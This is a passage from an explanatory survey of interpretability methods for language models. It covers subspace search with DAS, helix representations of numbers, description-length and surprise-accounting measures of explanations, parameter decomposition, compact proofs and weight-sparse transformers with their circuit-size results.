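DAS needs a separate training run for each k. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, removed this search with Boundless DAS, which learns k together with the rotation. As in mask learning for circuits, each rotated coordinate gets a mask value, which here sets how much of the source value replaces the base value. For a single variable that starts at the first coordinate, the mask is roughly:

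mask value of coordinate i = sigmoid((boundary − i) / temperature)

With a boundary of 300 and a temperature of 50, coordinate 200 gets a value of 0.88 and coordinate 400 gets 0.12. As training lowers the temperature, these values approach 1 and 0, and the boundary becomes the number of dimensions. Because the boundary can take any value, gradient descent can move it.

Wu and colleagues applied this to Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters, on the task of deciding whether a price lies between two limits. The model answered correctly 85 percent of the time. Two programs that check the price against one or both limits reached accuracies of 90 and 86 percent at the best location. Two others, based on the midpoint or on the interval as a whole, reached only 70 and 72 percent, compared with about 60 percent for a random rotation. Each successful variable needed 5 to 10 percent of the space,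 or roughly 200 to 400 of 4,096 dimensions.

The subspaces also worked with new price limits, with irrelevant text before the question, and with "True" and "False" as the answers. These checks matter because, even in a model with random weights, DAS found directions that shifted probability toward "yes" and "no", or toward "dog" and "give". The accuracy of those directions fell to 0 on all the same checks.

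### The 2025 benchmark

The *MIB* benchmark has a second track for methods that locate a variable inside a vector. Mueller and colleagues compared DAS, learned masks over the vector's coordinates, masks over sparse autoencoder features, and swapping the whole vector. The table gives each method's accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B, in percent, averaged across layers.

| Variable | DAS | Coordinates | Autoencoder features | Whole vector |
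|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right option, simple questions | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 |
| Position of the right option, science questions | 74 | 69 | 55 | 47 |
| Country of a city | 58 | 53 | 50 | 47 |
| The carried 1 in two-digit addition | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |

DAS did best, as expected, because it is the only method that learns its directions from the hypothesis. Swapping the whole vector did poorly because it changes every variable at once, while many tests require one to change and the others to stay the same. The results show that rotated directions isolate variables better than single coordinates do, but not how few directions are enough, because the track doesn't reward small subspaces.

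The same holds inside the S-inhibition heads of the IOI circuit, where a list of heads can't show how the name and position signals are divided. Assigning those signals to directions within the heads predicted the logit difference better than assigning them to whole heads.

Results were weakest for the carried 1. DAS reached 65 percent at Llama's best layer, and no method beat chance in Gemma-2 2B. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not have this variable, or may represent it in a form that a rotation cannot isolate.

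### Addition on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose a method of addition that has no carrying step. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and fitted the vector at each number's token with nine functions of the number a:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each period T places the numbers on a circle, and the linear term stretches the circles into a kind of helix. For T = 10, the angle gives the last digit. The sine term for T = 2, sin(2πa/2), is always 0 for whole numbers, so the fit uses at most eight dimensions.

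Addition then becomes rotation. On the circle for T = 10, 27 is at 252 degrees and 35 is at 180. The angles add up to 432 degrees, which is the same as 72 degrees, the position of 2, the last digit of 27 + 35. On the circle for T = 100, 27 is at 97.2 degrees and 35 is at 126, and the angles add up to 223.2 degrees, the position of 62.

To test the fit, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a prompt with a different first number and replaced the vector at that number's token with the helix value for the original number. They measured how much the logit of the original answer rose. The table gives the rise in GPT-J at the best layer for each method. The principal components are the nine directions along which the vectors vary most.

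| Task | Actual vector | Helix | Nine principal components | Polynomial with nine terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86 percent of the effect of the actual vector. Removing the helix dimensions hurts performance about as much as removing the whole vector, so they are close to sufficient and necessary at that token. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. But the model must use something outside the helix to multiply and to solve for x, so the number of dimensions needed to represent a number depends on the task.

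### Eight dimensions and 4,587 neurons

The same study also counted components in GPT-J. Patching 20 of the 448 attention heads gave 84 percent of the effect of patching all of them, and patching 11 of the 28 MLP layers gave 95 percent of the effect of patching all 28. The model still completed 80 percent of the prompts when only 4,587 neurons, 1 percent of the total, were kept and the others were set to their means.

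The two sizes differ by a factor of more than 500 because they measure different things. The dimension measures how much information about a number the model passes on from one place. The neuron count is the number of neurons that produce and use that information, and thousands of neurons can use the same compact representation.

The arithmetic neurons can follow narrow rules and still take their input from the helix. Consider a neuron that receives cos(2π(n − 6)/10), where n is the answer, and becomes active only above 0.9. The input is 1 when n ends in 6 and at most 0.81 otherwise, so the neuron is active only when the answer ends in 6, even though its input comes from a circle. In GPT-J, the inputs to the important neurons vary with the helix's periods. Replacing those inputs with fitted formulas preserved about 75 percent of the performance that the actual inputs gave.

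Researchers still disagree about whether the neurons jointly carry out one algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark think they do, but could not isolate the step that combines the helices for a and b into one for a + b. They also found that the helix for the answer explains Llama less well than the other two models. The least understood step depends on the MLP neurons, so the small dimension does not yet give a short account of the whole computation.

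### Directions the model does not normally use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that swapping a subspace can produce the predicted answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Suppose a vector has two coordinates. The first differs between prompts but doesn't affect the output. The second determines the output but is 0 on every prompt. If the source vector is (1, 0) and the base vector is (−1, 0), swapping the whole vector leaves the output at 0.

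Swapping only the component along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 changes the base vector to (0, 1) and the output to 1. The swap activates the dormant coordinate using a difference in the unread one, so the diagonal only seems to carry the variable.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find such a direction in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to IOI. They argue that similar directions probably exist in most MLP layers between two communicating components. They also found a direction in the residual stream, and further experiments supported the view that it was genuine, so they object only to relying on the swap alone.

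*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) quotes a 2024 reply by Wu and colleagues, who had also developed Boundless DAS. They would treat well-supported cases as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". This is reasonable if the aim is to learn what the model could do, but a count of what the model uses on ordinary prompts should leave out dormant routes.

Tanyel and Ayvaz measured how often swapping a learned direction has a larger effect than swapping the whole vector. At the final vector, swapping the whole vector reproduces the source prompt's output exactly, so any larger effect goes beyond the model's own behavior. Swapping a single DAS direction had a larger effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model, typically 1.6 to 3 times as large. The rest of the vector reduces this effect, much as negative name movers do, and the single-direction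 swap leaves that part out.

The usual training objective rewards this excess. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the model's own effect, the median difference between the two effects fell to 3 percent. In six small models, DAS had a larger effect than the whole-vector swap at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output even though the whole-vector swap had no significant positive effect, but most of those changes were tiny.

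This makes k less reliable as a measure of size. A circuit found by a search is an upper bound on the smallest circuit, but a learned subspace can be too small. If the measured effect of one direction is exaggerated enough to pass the test, the search stops at k = 1, even if the model spreads the information over ten directions. Researchers can check for this by reporting the whole-vector effect at the same place. The helix is less vulnerable to this problem because Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted it to the vectors, not to the output, and replaced the entire vector with the fitted one.

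### Maps that can fit anything

DAS allows only rotations when mapping vectors to variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm if this map is unrestricted, so a successful match would give no information about the network.

A count of dimensions is also meaningless without a restriction such as linearity. A nonlinear map can pack 0.31 and 0.72 into the single number 0.3172 and unpack them later, which reduces two dimensions to one. The helix satisfies the linearity restriction because its fitted vectors lie in a linear subspace, even though cosines are nonlinear functions of the number being represented.

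More flexible maps can raise scores. Arad and colleagues report that adding nonlinear functions to DAS during training improved average accuracy for a city's country in Llama 3.1 8B from 58 to 70 percent. Nonlinearity did not help with the carried 1, where the one nonlinear version tested scored 53 percent, against 54 for DAS. They warn that a nonlinear map may learn the variable instead of finding it in the model.

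The restriction to linear maps seems to have caused few problems so far. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a variable nonlinearly, though some small recurrent networks do.

### What it takes to state a direction

A neuron has an address, a layer and an index, but a learned direction has none. Someone who wants to state it has to write out its entries. A subspace of k dimensions in a space of d dimensions takes k × (d − k) independent numbers:

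| Explanation, with vectors of 4,096 dimensions | Numbers to state |
|---|---|
| 200 neurons, each by layer and index | 400 |
| One direction | 4,095 |
| Eight directions | 32,704 |
| 5 percent of the space (205 directions) | 797,655 |

Boundless DAS trains a full rotation matrix with 16.8 million entries, but most of them only describe coordinates that the method doesn't swap. Describing the helix takes coefficients as well as a subspace, or about 33,000 numbers for eight functions. Kantamneni and Tegmark fit these numbers separately at each layer.

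The comparison unfairly favors neurons, because a neuron's address is useful only to someone who already has the model's weights. Some directions also have a short description, such as the average difference between the vectors for singular and plural subjects, which anyone with the model and the prompts can recompute. For other directions, the number of bits needed depends on how precisely one must state each entry to preserve the behavior.

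## Measuring an explanation in bits

Counts of heads, neurons and dimensions have no common unit, and none of them includes the cost of an explanation's mistakes. Bits can measure both. According to the minimum description length principle, the best explanation is the one with the smallest total:

description length = bits that state the explanation + bits that correct its errors

Suppose a model answers yes or no to 1,000 prompts, and we have three rules for predicting its answers. To correct a rule, we list the prompts it gets wrong.

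| Rule | Bits to state it | Wrong predictions | Bits to list them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 282 | 332 |
| B | 150 | 10 | 78 | 228 |
| C | 400 | 0 | 0 | 400 |

Listing all the answers without a rule takes 1,000 bits, so every rule is an improvement, and B is the best. A faithfulness target sets in advance how many errors are acceptable, while description length adds the bits needed to correct each one. A longer rule is therefore worthwhile only if it saves more bits in corrections than it adds.

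### Eight components in bits

Oskin's search found that a median of 8 of a model's 46,080 neurons and attention dimensions could produce its predicted token when the others at that position were zeroed. Naming 8 components out of 46,080 takes

log2(46,080^8 / 8!) ≈ 109 bits

A reader without the model's weights would need those too. Each component reads from the residual stream through 768 weights and writes to it through another 768. At 16 bits per weight, writing these out for eight components takes 8 × 1,536 × 16 = 196,608 bits, about 1,800 times as many as a reader with the weights needs. This count excludes the query and key weights, about 98,000 per head, which determine which positions an attention head attends to.

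Closing this gap would require a short account of what the components do. One 60-character sentence for each of the 8 components, at 8 bits per character, takes 3,840 bits in total. But a sentence such as "raises the logits of names that occurred earlier" leaves out the strength of the effect and its exceptions, and adding those details takes more bits. The total could stay near 3,840 bits or approach the number of bits needed for the weights, and we can't tell which from the number of components.

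Even 109 bits is more than it takes to state a single prediction. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so stating the predicted token takes 16 bits. An explanation can save bits only if many predictions share the same material. Writing out the weights of all 46,080 components once takes 1.1 billion bits, and then each prediction takes only 109 more. After about 5,800 predictions, this uses fewer bits in total than writing out 8 components every time.

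### Features as a code

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat a sparse autoencoder as a code for sending a model's internal vectors to someone else. The sender transmits the feature dictionary once and, for each token, a list of the active features and their strengths. The list takes at most about

active features × (bits per strength + log2(dictionary size))

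Their example is a public autoencoder for layer 8 of GPT-2, with 25,000 features, of which 65 are active per token. At 7 bits per feature strength, its code takes 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for sending all 768 numbers at the same precision. They also consider a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. Only one of its features is active at a time, so a count of active features would wrongly rank it first, but naming that feature takes about 2,000 bits. They report 13,993 bits for this case, which does not follow from their formula, but the autoencoder's code is the shortest of the three with either figure.

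The saving of almost 4,000 bits per token is less impressive than it looks. The autoencoder captures only 93 percent of the variance, which Ayonrinde and colleagues concede makes the comparison slightly unfair. By a standard result in information theory, an ideal code for the 768 numbers would need at most about 1,470 bits if it could also lose 7 percent of the variance. Much of the saving may therefore come from discarding detail. The 1,405 bits also exclude the dictionary, which takes 307 million bits at 16 bits per number. At 4,000 bits saved per token, it takes about 77,000 tokens to offset the dictionary.

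Description length is more helpful for deciding when to split a feature. Larger dictionaries tend to replace one feature with several narrower ones. Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate this with two features, A and B, and a possible third that stands for both together. The table applies their formulas to a case where A and B are each present on 10 percent of tokens.

| Tokens with both A and B | Dictionary | Active features per token | Bits per token |
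|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | A, B | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 1 percent | only A, only B, both | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| 9 percent | A, B | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 9 percent | only A, only B, both | 0.11 | 0.60 |

Adding the third feature always lowers the number of active features, but it shortens the code only if A and B often occur together.

Ayonrinde and colleagues also trained autoencoders on images of handwritten digits and compared autoencoders with equal reconstruction error. The features looked like pen strokes when the code was shortest, like whole digits when fewer features were active, and like small fragments when more were active. A short code can still be unreadable, as compressed files are, so Ayonrinde and colleagues also require that a reader can understand each feature separately and add up the results.

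### Decomposing the weights

A code for activations explains little about how the model computes one vector from another, because that depends on the model's weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, applied description length to the weights. Their method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. It aims to make each component simple and to use as few components as possible for each input.

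They measure simplicity by rank. A matrix of rank one reads a single direction and writes a single direction, and a matrix of rank two is a sum of two such matrices. The description length for one input is

sum over active components of (log2(number of components) + α × rank)

The first term is the number of bits needed to name the component, and α is the number of bits added for each rank. Suppose there are 10,000 components, so each name takes 13.3 bits. Two rank-one components are each active on 100 inputs, 80 of which they share. Kept separate, they take 200 × (13.3 + α) bits. Merged into one component of rank two, they take 120 × (13.3 + 2α) bits, because the merged component is active on 120 inputs. Merging takes fewer bits if α is below about 27. At α = 0 everything merges into one component, the whole network, and if α is very large every component has rank one. The number of mechanisms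 therefore depends on the value of α, which the researcher chooses.

APD worked on toy networks, including one where it separated 100 functions that the network computed with only 50 neurons. But it required a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings, so Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) developed a more scalable version in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. APD keeps a fixed number of top-ranked components, whereas the newer version uses rank-one subcomponents and learns to predict which of them matter for each input (*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, 2025).

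Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), has four requirements:

- The subcomponents, plus a small remainder for each matrix, add up to the original weights.
- As few subcomponents as possible matter at any token.
- The output stays the same when the unimportant subcomponents are ablated, fully or partly, in any combination.
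- Each subcomponent is as simple as possible.

Training works roughly as follows:

1. A second network reads the model's activations and gives every subcomponent an importance between 0 and 1 at each token.
2. The algorithm multiplies each subcomponent by a number between its importance and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays fully on, while one with an importance of 0 may take any strength.
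3. It chooses these multipliers in two ways, at random and by searching for the values that change the output most.
4. It adjusts the subcomponents and the second network to keep the output close to the original in both cases. Penalties lower the importances, discourage subcomponents from being active too often and shrink the remainders.

The search for damaging multipliers is meant to rule out decompositions that act as lookup tables. Such a decomposition could have one component for each training example that reproduces the right output, plus a final component that makes the sum equal the original weights. It would need only one component per example, but it would reveal nothing about how the network works. It fails when the unimportant components can be on at the same time, because they interfere with the output.

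Counting bits also justifies the penalty on frequent activity. A rounding error in a subcomponent does damage every time the model uses that subcomponent, so frequently used ones need more precise numbers. If the damage grows with the square of the rounding error, a subcomponent used 16 times as often needs two more bits per number.

Bushnaq and colleagues allowed 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were still in use after training. On average, 205 mattered at each token, or 2.1 percent of those in use. Identifying those 205 takes about 1,440 bits if the reader already has all 9,972. Writing out their weights takes 5 million to 13 million bits, depending on which matrices they belong to.

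The 9,972 subcomponents contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million in the matrices they replace, so the full set is not clearly shorter than the model. The saving comes from the small part of the set that is needed for each token, which contains about 1 to 3 percent as many numbers as the original matrices.

Keeping only the subcomponents with nonzero importance raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12 percent of its training. This increase is only a third of a bit per token. A large loss of ability can therefore add very little to a plain bit count, so researchers may want to weight errors more heavily.

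The researcher's choices affect the number of subcomponents in use less than they affect the size of a feature dictionary. In a separate test with a slightly different threshold, Bushnaq and colleagues allowed eight times as many subcomponents, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. With transcoders, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

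### Six subcomponents or 150

To find a circuit for one prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues keep the subcomponents fixed and learn new importances that preserve only that prediction. They did this with the adversarial search for all four predictions, and also without it for three of them.

| Prediction | Circuit size with adversarial search | Circuit size without it |
|---|---|---|
| "her" after "The princess lost" | 150 | 6 |
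| "his" after "The prince lost" | 160 | 6 |
| ">" after "< u , v" | 158 | 14 |
| ">" after "< u" | 162 | not given |

The first two large circuits share 95 subcomponents at the same positions, so their union has 215.

The six subcomponents for "her" form two pathways. One carries information about gender forward from "princess", and the other responds to the verb "lost". The six can produce the answer on their own: with all other subcomponents off, they give "her" a probability of 0.90, compared with 0.59 in the full model. But when the search can choose how strongly to turn on the other subcomponents, the probability falls below 0.0005, because the six can't suppress the pathways that lead to other answers.

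The circuit of six would pass an ordinary sufficiency test because that test ablates everything else at once. The adversarial test is much harder, and even the circuit of 150 doesn't fully pass it, since the probability of "her" falls to 0.44.

Some of the difference between 6 and 150 subcomponents arises because the search that found 6 penalized size about eleven times as heavily as the one that found 150. For "< u , v", the penalties differed only by a factor of two, but the circuits still had 14 and 158 subcomponents, so the adversarial requirement seems to account for most of that difference.

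It is also unclear how strong the adversarial search should be. When Bushnaq and colleagues tested the full decomposition, the KL divergence from the original model rose from 0.83 with 20 search steps to 40 with 320, so the supposedly unimportant subcomponents could still destroy the output. They argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, because unused parts of a network may each add a little noise that normally cancels out, and a strong enough search can keep only the noise that pushes in one direction. A circuit size from this method therefore needs to be reported with the search strength, just as an ordinary circuit size needs to be reported with its faithfulness target.

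Bushnaq and colleagues ultimately want a short description of the computation, but their method minimizes the length of the description of the weights that matter on each input, which they call "merely a proxy measure." Their circuit diagrams show how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a given prompt, but nobody could calculate the model's output from a diagram alone. They also say they lack a general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

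Even for the weights, the best description depends on how many inputs the reader wants to understand. A reader studying a whole dataset can receive the full set of components once and then needs only their names for each input, while a reader studying a single input needs the weights written out. When Bushnaq and colleagues group subcomponents into larger components, they add the two description lengths, which gives the same formula as in APD. α then expresses how much the researcher cares about the reader with only one input.

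### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research organization, proposes a related measure for explaining why a given network behaves as it does. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* defines it as follows:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behavior given the explanation

The first term counts the coincidences listed in the explanation, and the second measures how unlikely the behavior still is once the reader knows about them. ARC's example is a random-looking circuit of logic gates that has eight inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of their values.

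| What the explanation points out | Bits for the explanation | Bits that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of its four possible inputs, so after the first observation each TRUE has a surprise of log2(4/3), or 0.415 bits. The surprise for all 256 outputs adds up to 106.25 bits. All the observations together show that one half of the circuit is the negation of the other. One of the two halves must therefore be TRUE, so the last gate always outputs TRUE.

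The pattern of NOT gates saves almost no bits by itself, although the final explanation depends on it. A search that adds one observation at a time and stops when the total barely falls could easily end at 107 bits. Rankings of single components have the same weakness when a behavior needs several components together.

The shortest description of the 256 outputs is "always TRUE", which takes far fewer than 23 bits but doesn't explain why the circuit behaves this way. Surprise accounting assumes that the reader can see the circuit and wants to understand it. Someone who couldn't see it would need another 21 bits for the gates and possible NOTs in one half, which ARC chose at random. The other half then follows from the explanation.

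ARC knew that 23 bits was about the best possible total because it had built the circuit. For a trained network, ARC suggests comparing the total with the amount of optimization that went into producing the behavior. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. By this standard, a lookup table can be a good explanation if nothing else has a lower total, which may be the case for some memorized facts.

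### Shorter proofs and weaker guarantees

An explanation can also help prove that a model's accuracy is at least a certain value, as *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) shows. The paper estimates each proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute the guaranteed accuracy. A good explanation should make the proof shorter without lowering the guaranteed accuracy much.

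Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP layer, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models attend more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and then copy the number they attend to. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, and the table gives average results for four of them.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
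|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 0.9992 | 2^47 | 2^30 |
| Check inputs with at most three distinct numbers | 0.953 | 2^25 | 2^14 |
| Check only pairs of numbers, with a better method for adding error bounds | 0.702 | 2^21 | 2^13 |
| Check only pairs of numbers, without that method | 0.349 | 2^21 | 2^13 |

The last column gives the number of values that would still be needed to describe the model's behavior if the proof's assumptions about its structure were correct.

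Checking every input means running the model on all 16.8 million sequences. The second proof is about four million times shorter, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. It relies on the fact that if one of these transformers is right on certain simpler sequences built from the numbers in an input, it must also be right on that input. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 points. The models' actual accuracy is the same in every row, so the guarantees fall because the shorter proofs account for less of it.

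The shorter proofs give much weaker guarantees because they must allow for the worst case in everything they leave unexplained. For example, the matrix that determines attention between numbers is nearly rank one, with its largest part about 620 times as strong as the next. This matrix is a product of several others, and simplifying each of them separately introduces a small error each time. Unless a proof establishes how these errors combine, it must allow for all of them reinforcing one another, which makes the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to such proofs, and suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors stay small.

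The adversarial search in VPD is a weaker version of the same test, because it looks for damaging values for the unimportant parts, while a proof has to cover every possible value.

The results also suggest that a proof can measure the quality of an explanation. Some of the proofs treat the attention matrix as having rank one, and these gave tighter guarantees for models whose attention matrix was closer to rank one. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of explanations found by other methods.

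ARC helped fund this research but considers proofs unworkable for large networks, because a proof has to account for every incidental interaction between parts. It prefers heuristic explanations, which assume that parts are unrelated until someone points out a relationship. For the same kind of model, ARC's heuristic estimate was much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were. But the estimate is not proven, and a newly discovered relationship can change it.

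ARC later studied how such estimates should change as someone supplies more arguments. In a simple case, the quantity is a sum of twenty terms, each with a default estimate of 4.5. Once the first two terms are known to be 5 and 4, the estimate should be 5 + 4 + 18 × 4.5 = 90. Once all twenty are known, it should be the exact sum.

A later talk, *Low probability estimation*, describes a move to simpler networks with random weights and a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. Under this conjecture, if random sampling can estimate a quantity, an algorithm that uses the network's structure should be able to estimate it at least as well. Researchers would then judge an explanation by the accuracy of the estimates it supports, and its length in bits would matter less. *Returning to ARC* says that ARC plans to use mechanistic explanations to detect and address misalignment, which makes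 the accuracy of the resulting estimates especially important.

### The choice of language

A description can look short because its language already contains part of the explanation. If a language has a one-bit word for "the 26 heads of the IOI circuit", naming that circuit takes one bit, but the rest of the explanation is in the word's definition. A fair comparison has to include the length of the definition in bits or assume that every reader already has it.

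In theory, the choice of language has a limited effect. An object's shortest descriptions in two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by at most the length of a program that translates between them. A difference of 10,000 bits hardly matters for a billion-bit description of a whole model. But it could reverse the order of two explanations that take 109 and 608 bits, so small explanations are comparable only when they use the same language.

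The length of an English description also depends on what the reader already knows. "Find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, output the remaining one" takes only 608 bits at 8 bits per character because the reader knows what a name is. A reader who didn't would need a list, and 1,000 names at 16 bits each take 16,000 bits. GPT-2's weights have to contain some way of recognizing names, which the English sentence leaves out.

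## Models trained to have small circuits

A circuit's size alone doesn't show whether the behavior needs that many components or the model just happens to spread it over that many. Training a second model can help distinguish these cases. If it predicts text equally well but does the same task with a much smaller circuit, the first model's circuit was larger than the behavior requires. The adversarially trained GPT-2 that needed fewer edges for IOI was an accidental example. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI deliberately trained models to have small circuits in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*.

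### Forcing weights to zero

Gao and colleagues trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept started at 100 percent and fell steadily over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few dimensions of the residual stream, which discouraged spreading one concept over many dimensions.

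The units are much smaller than attention heads or MLP layers. A node is one neuron, one dimension inside an attention head, or one dimension that a layer reads from the residual stream or writes to it. An edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads one dimension and writes to one dimension makes a circuit of 3 nodes and 2 edges.

Each of the 20 test tasks has two possible next tokens. In one task, the model has to close a string with the type of quote that opened it. In others, it has to close a list with one bracket or two, or remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, Gao and colleagues learned an on/off mask over the nodes, the same for all prompts and positions, and replaced the activations of the masked nodes with their averages over ordinary training text. They looked for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, at which the right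 token typically has a probability of about 86 percent. They did 256 pruning runs with different settings for each combination of model and task, and the resulting circuits were much smaller than those found by ranking nodes by attribution.

On average across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense (ordinary) model with the same pretraining loss. The ratio was similar at other target losses.

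### Nine edges, and some that the diagram leaves out

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is active on any opening quote, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the quote and copies the second neuron's signal to the final position, where it raises the logit of the matching quote. The two neurons and the head's two active channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, so this task does not use 32 of them.

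The circuit for closing lists looks even smaller, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, but these counts describe a version that Gao and colleagues simplified by hand. They left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that seemed redundant, and rescaled two activations to compensate. The omitted components have 1,217 edges to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues checked that replacing the omitted parts with simple substitutes does little damage to the model's predictions, but they warn that such rescaling can hide superposition.

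The summary is still useful for prediction. The model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, so the average should shrink as the list gets longer. As the circuit implies, the full model failed to close long nested lists correctly.

### What sparsity costs

For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but text prediction worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improves both circuit size and prediction, because the same number of nonzero weights can be placed in more positions. But Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in November 2026.

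Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, partly because graphics processors work best on solid blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues therefore do not expect to train frontier models this way. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes two possible solutions, which are to make training more efficient or to extract sparse circuits from existing dense models.

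### Bridges to a dense model

Gao and colleagues made a first attempt at the second approach by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one. Before every attention and MLP layer, a pair of learned maps called a bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. Training rewards accurate translation. It also rewards outputs that match the dense model's when a bridge passes activations from the early layers of one model to the later layers of the other.

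In the first of two tests, Gao and colleagues chose a sparse-model node that represents quote type. They gave both models a double-quoted string, changed the node to its value for a single-quoted string, and sent the change across the bridge. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. In the second test, changing a node that indicates whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

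These results are very preliminary, since they involve only two hand-picked nodes and one dense model with four layers. They show that a direction taken from the sparse model can steer the dense one, but it might do so through a pathway the dense model doesn't normally use. They also don't show how many components the dense model needs for either task.

### What pruning can get wrong

The strongest criticism concerns the search for circuits rather than the training. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories and pruned them for three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, a simplified version of IOI, and ending a sentence with a question mark or a period. The experiments mostly reproduced the main result, with the sparse models having smaller circuits than the dense model on the first two tasks. On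 the third, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

Drori then compared what the components do in the pruned circuit and in the full model.

| What Drori examined | Full model | Pruned circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention from the last token in the pronoun task | mostly on the name | equal on all tokens |
| A node in an IOI circuit | positive on male names | negative on female names |
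| A node in a question circuit | does not distinguish questions | negative on questions, near zero elsewhere |
| IOI prompts with two names of the same gender | right 81 percent of the time | often almost always wrong |

The last row shows how a circuit can pass its test by following the wrong rule. A typical prompt is "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", and the answer is "him". Drori pruned only on prompts where the two names differ in gender. On those prompts, the gender of the first name and the opposite of the second name's gender give the same answer, so a circuit can use either. Out of 100 pruning runs on one model, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those produced circuits that use the second name. The full model can't be relying on that rule, because it would then fail when both names have the same gender.

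Pruning can even produce a behavior that the model presumably never had. Drori used pruning to look for circuits that output "when" after a sentence about a woman and "is" after one about a man. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95 percent accuracy. That is more than the roughly 10 needed for the ordinary pronoun task, but still very few.

### Why pruning works on random networks

Drori also cites earlier work in which networks with random weights performed well on vision tasks after similar masks were applied. This is possible because choosing a mask is itself a kind of training. Twenty random numbers between −1 and 1 have about a million subsets, and at least one will usually add up to almost exactly 1. A network with thousands of nodes has far more subsets of nodes, and gradient descent can search them for one whose outputs happen to fit the task.

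A commenter objected that this is just the lottery ticket hypothesis, which says that a large random network contains small subnetworks that train well. Drori replied that those subnetworks still have their weights trained, whereas in the vision results only the mask was learned. The vision results are therefore a more serious problem for circuit counts, because a small circuit can do the task without reflecting anything the model learned.

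Researchers can also use a random network as a control by running the same search, with the same loss target, on an untrained copy of the model. If the trained model's circuit has 10 nodes and the untrained copy's has 1,000, most of the difference comes from what the model learned. If the untrained copy's circuit has 15, the count mainly measures how well the search can assemble a solution. Drori did not run this control on a language model, and the nonsense task is only a partial substitute because it uses a trained model.

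### The removal test and other replies

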